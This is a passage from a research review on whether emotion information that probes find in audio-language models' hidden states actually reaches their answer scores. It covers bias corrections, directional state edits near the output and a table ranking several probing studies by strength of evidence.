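b_k = −ln p̂_k + ¼ Σ ln p̂_j

to that option's score. With average probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the most popular option loses 0.59 and the least popular gains 0.79. This uses no emotion labels, though it assumes that the four emotions are about equally common. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations, by 1.0 to 13.9 points. These models therefore make some errors because a standing preference outweighs evidence that has reached the scores, as with lopsided verb pairs.

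To find out whether the remaining information affects the answer, Peng and Nuchged went one to four layers below the top of the network. They selected four directions that carried emotion information but lay outside the directions the output head uses for the options. They then paired recordings in which the same actor spoke the same sentence with different emotions, and replaced one state's component in those directions with the other's:

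h_new = h + P(h_other − h)

Replacing the chosen directions, which lie outside the output head's own, changed the answer at most 2.1 percentage points more often than replacing four random directions did. Replacing the head's own directions changed it 1.8 to 36.3 points more often. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference. For Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, the edit outside the head's directions had an effect of 2.1 points, compared with 33.4 for the edit within them, even though it was more than twice as large.

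The result is limited because the test edits a state so close to the output that few layers remain that could move information into the directions the head reads. When the researchers repeated the test at layer 20 of Qwen2-Audio, the two edits had equal effects. The emotion information did shift the option scores there, but usually by too little to change the answer. Replacing the whole state also changed 88.3% of Audio-Flamingo-3's answers on CREMA-D, while replacing only the head's directions changed 11.8% and replacing only the probe's directions changed 0.4%. Much of what determines the answer therefore lies outside both sets of directions.

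Phi-4-MM's errors are closer to recognition failures, because information about emotion isn't available in a form that affects the answer. The option scores contain hardly any of it, and nothing suggests that the model ever uses what a probe finds in the full state. Such a probe would still classify most of the errors as rule-application failures.

### Strength of the evidence

The table starts with the strongest evidence and ends with the weakest.

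| Study | Does the state encode the feature? | Does the answer depend on what the probe reads? | Does "encoded but not expressed" hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and Nuchged | Yes, for new speakers and after controls for 20 acoustic measures | Tested, with little effect near the output | For about a third of the gap |
| *Attention Deficits in Language Models* | Yes in the easiest setting, less clearly in the others | Not tested | Probably, over short distances |
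| Datta and colleagues | The spelling, yes; the count, uncertain | Not tested | In part, with some loss before the answer |
| Khoshnoodi and Bargal | Partly, but the probe may do some of the counting | Not tested | Open |
| Ding and Zhang | Yes in the controlled stories, which the model also gets right | Tested, but the tests can't decide it | Not shown by the probe; changes of format support it |

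This order depends more on the studies' controls than on the size of the gap between probe and answer. Ding and Zhang report one of the largest gaps, and it is the hardest to interpret. Peng and Nuchged's reader on the output scores would be easy to add to the other studies, since it needs only scores the models already compute. For repeated actions, it would show how much of the error comes from a preference for certain numbers, and how much information about the count never reaches the scores.
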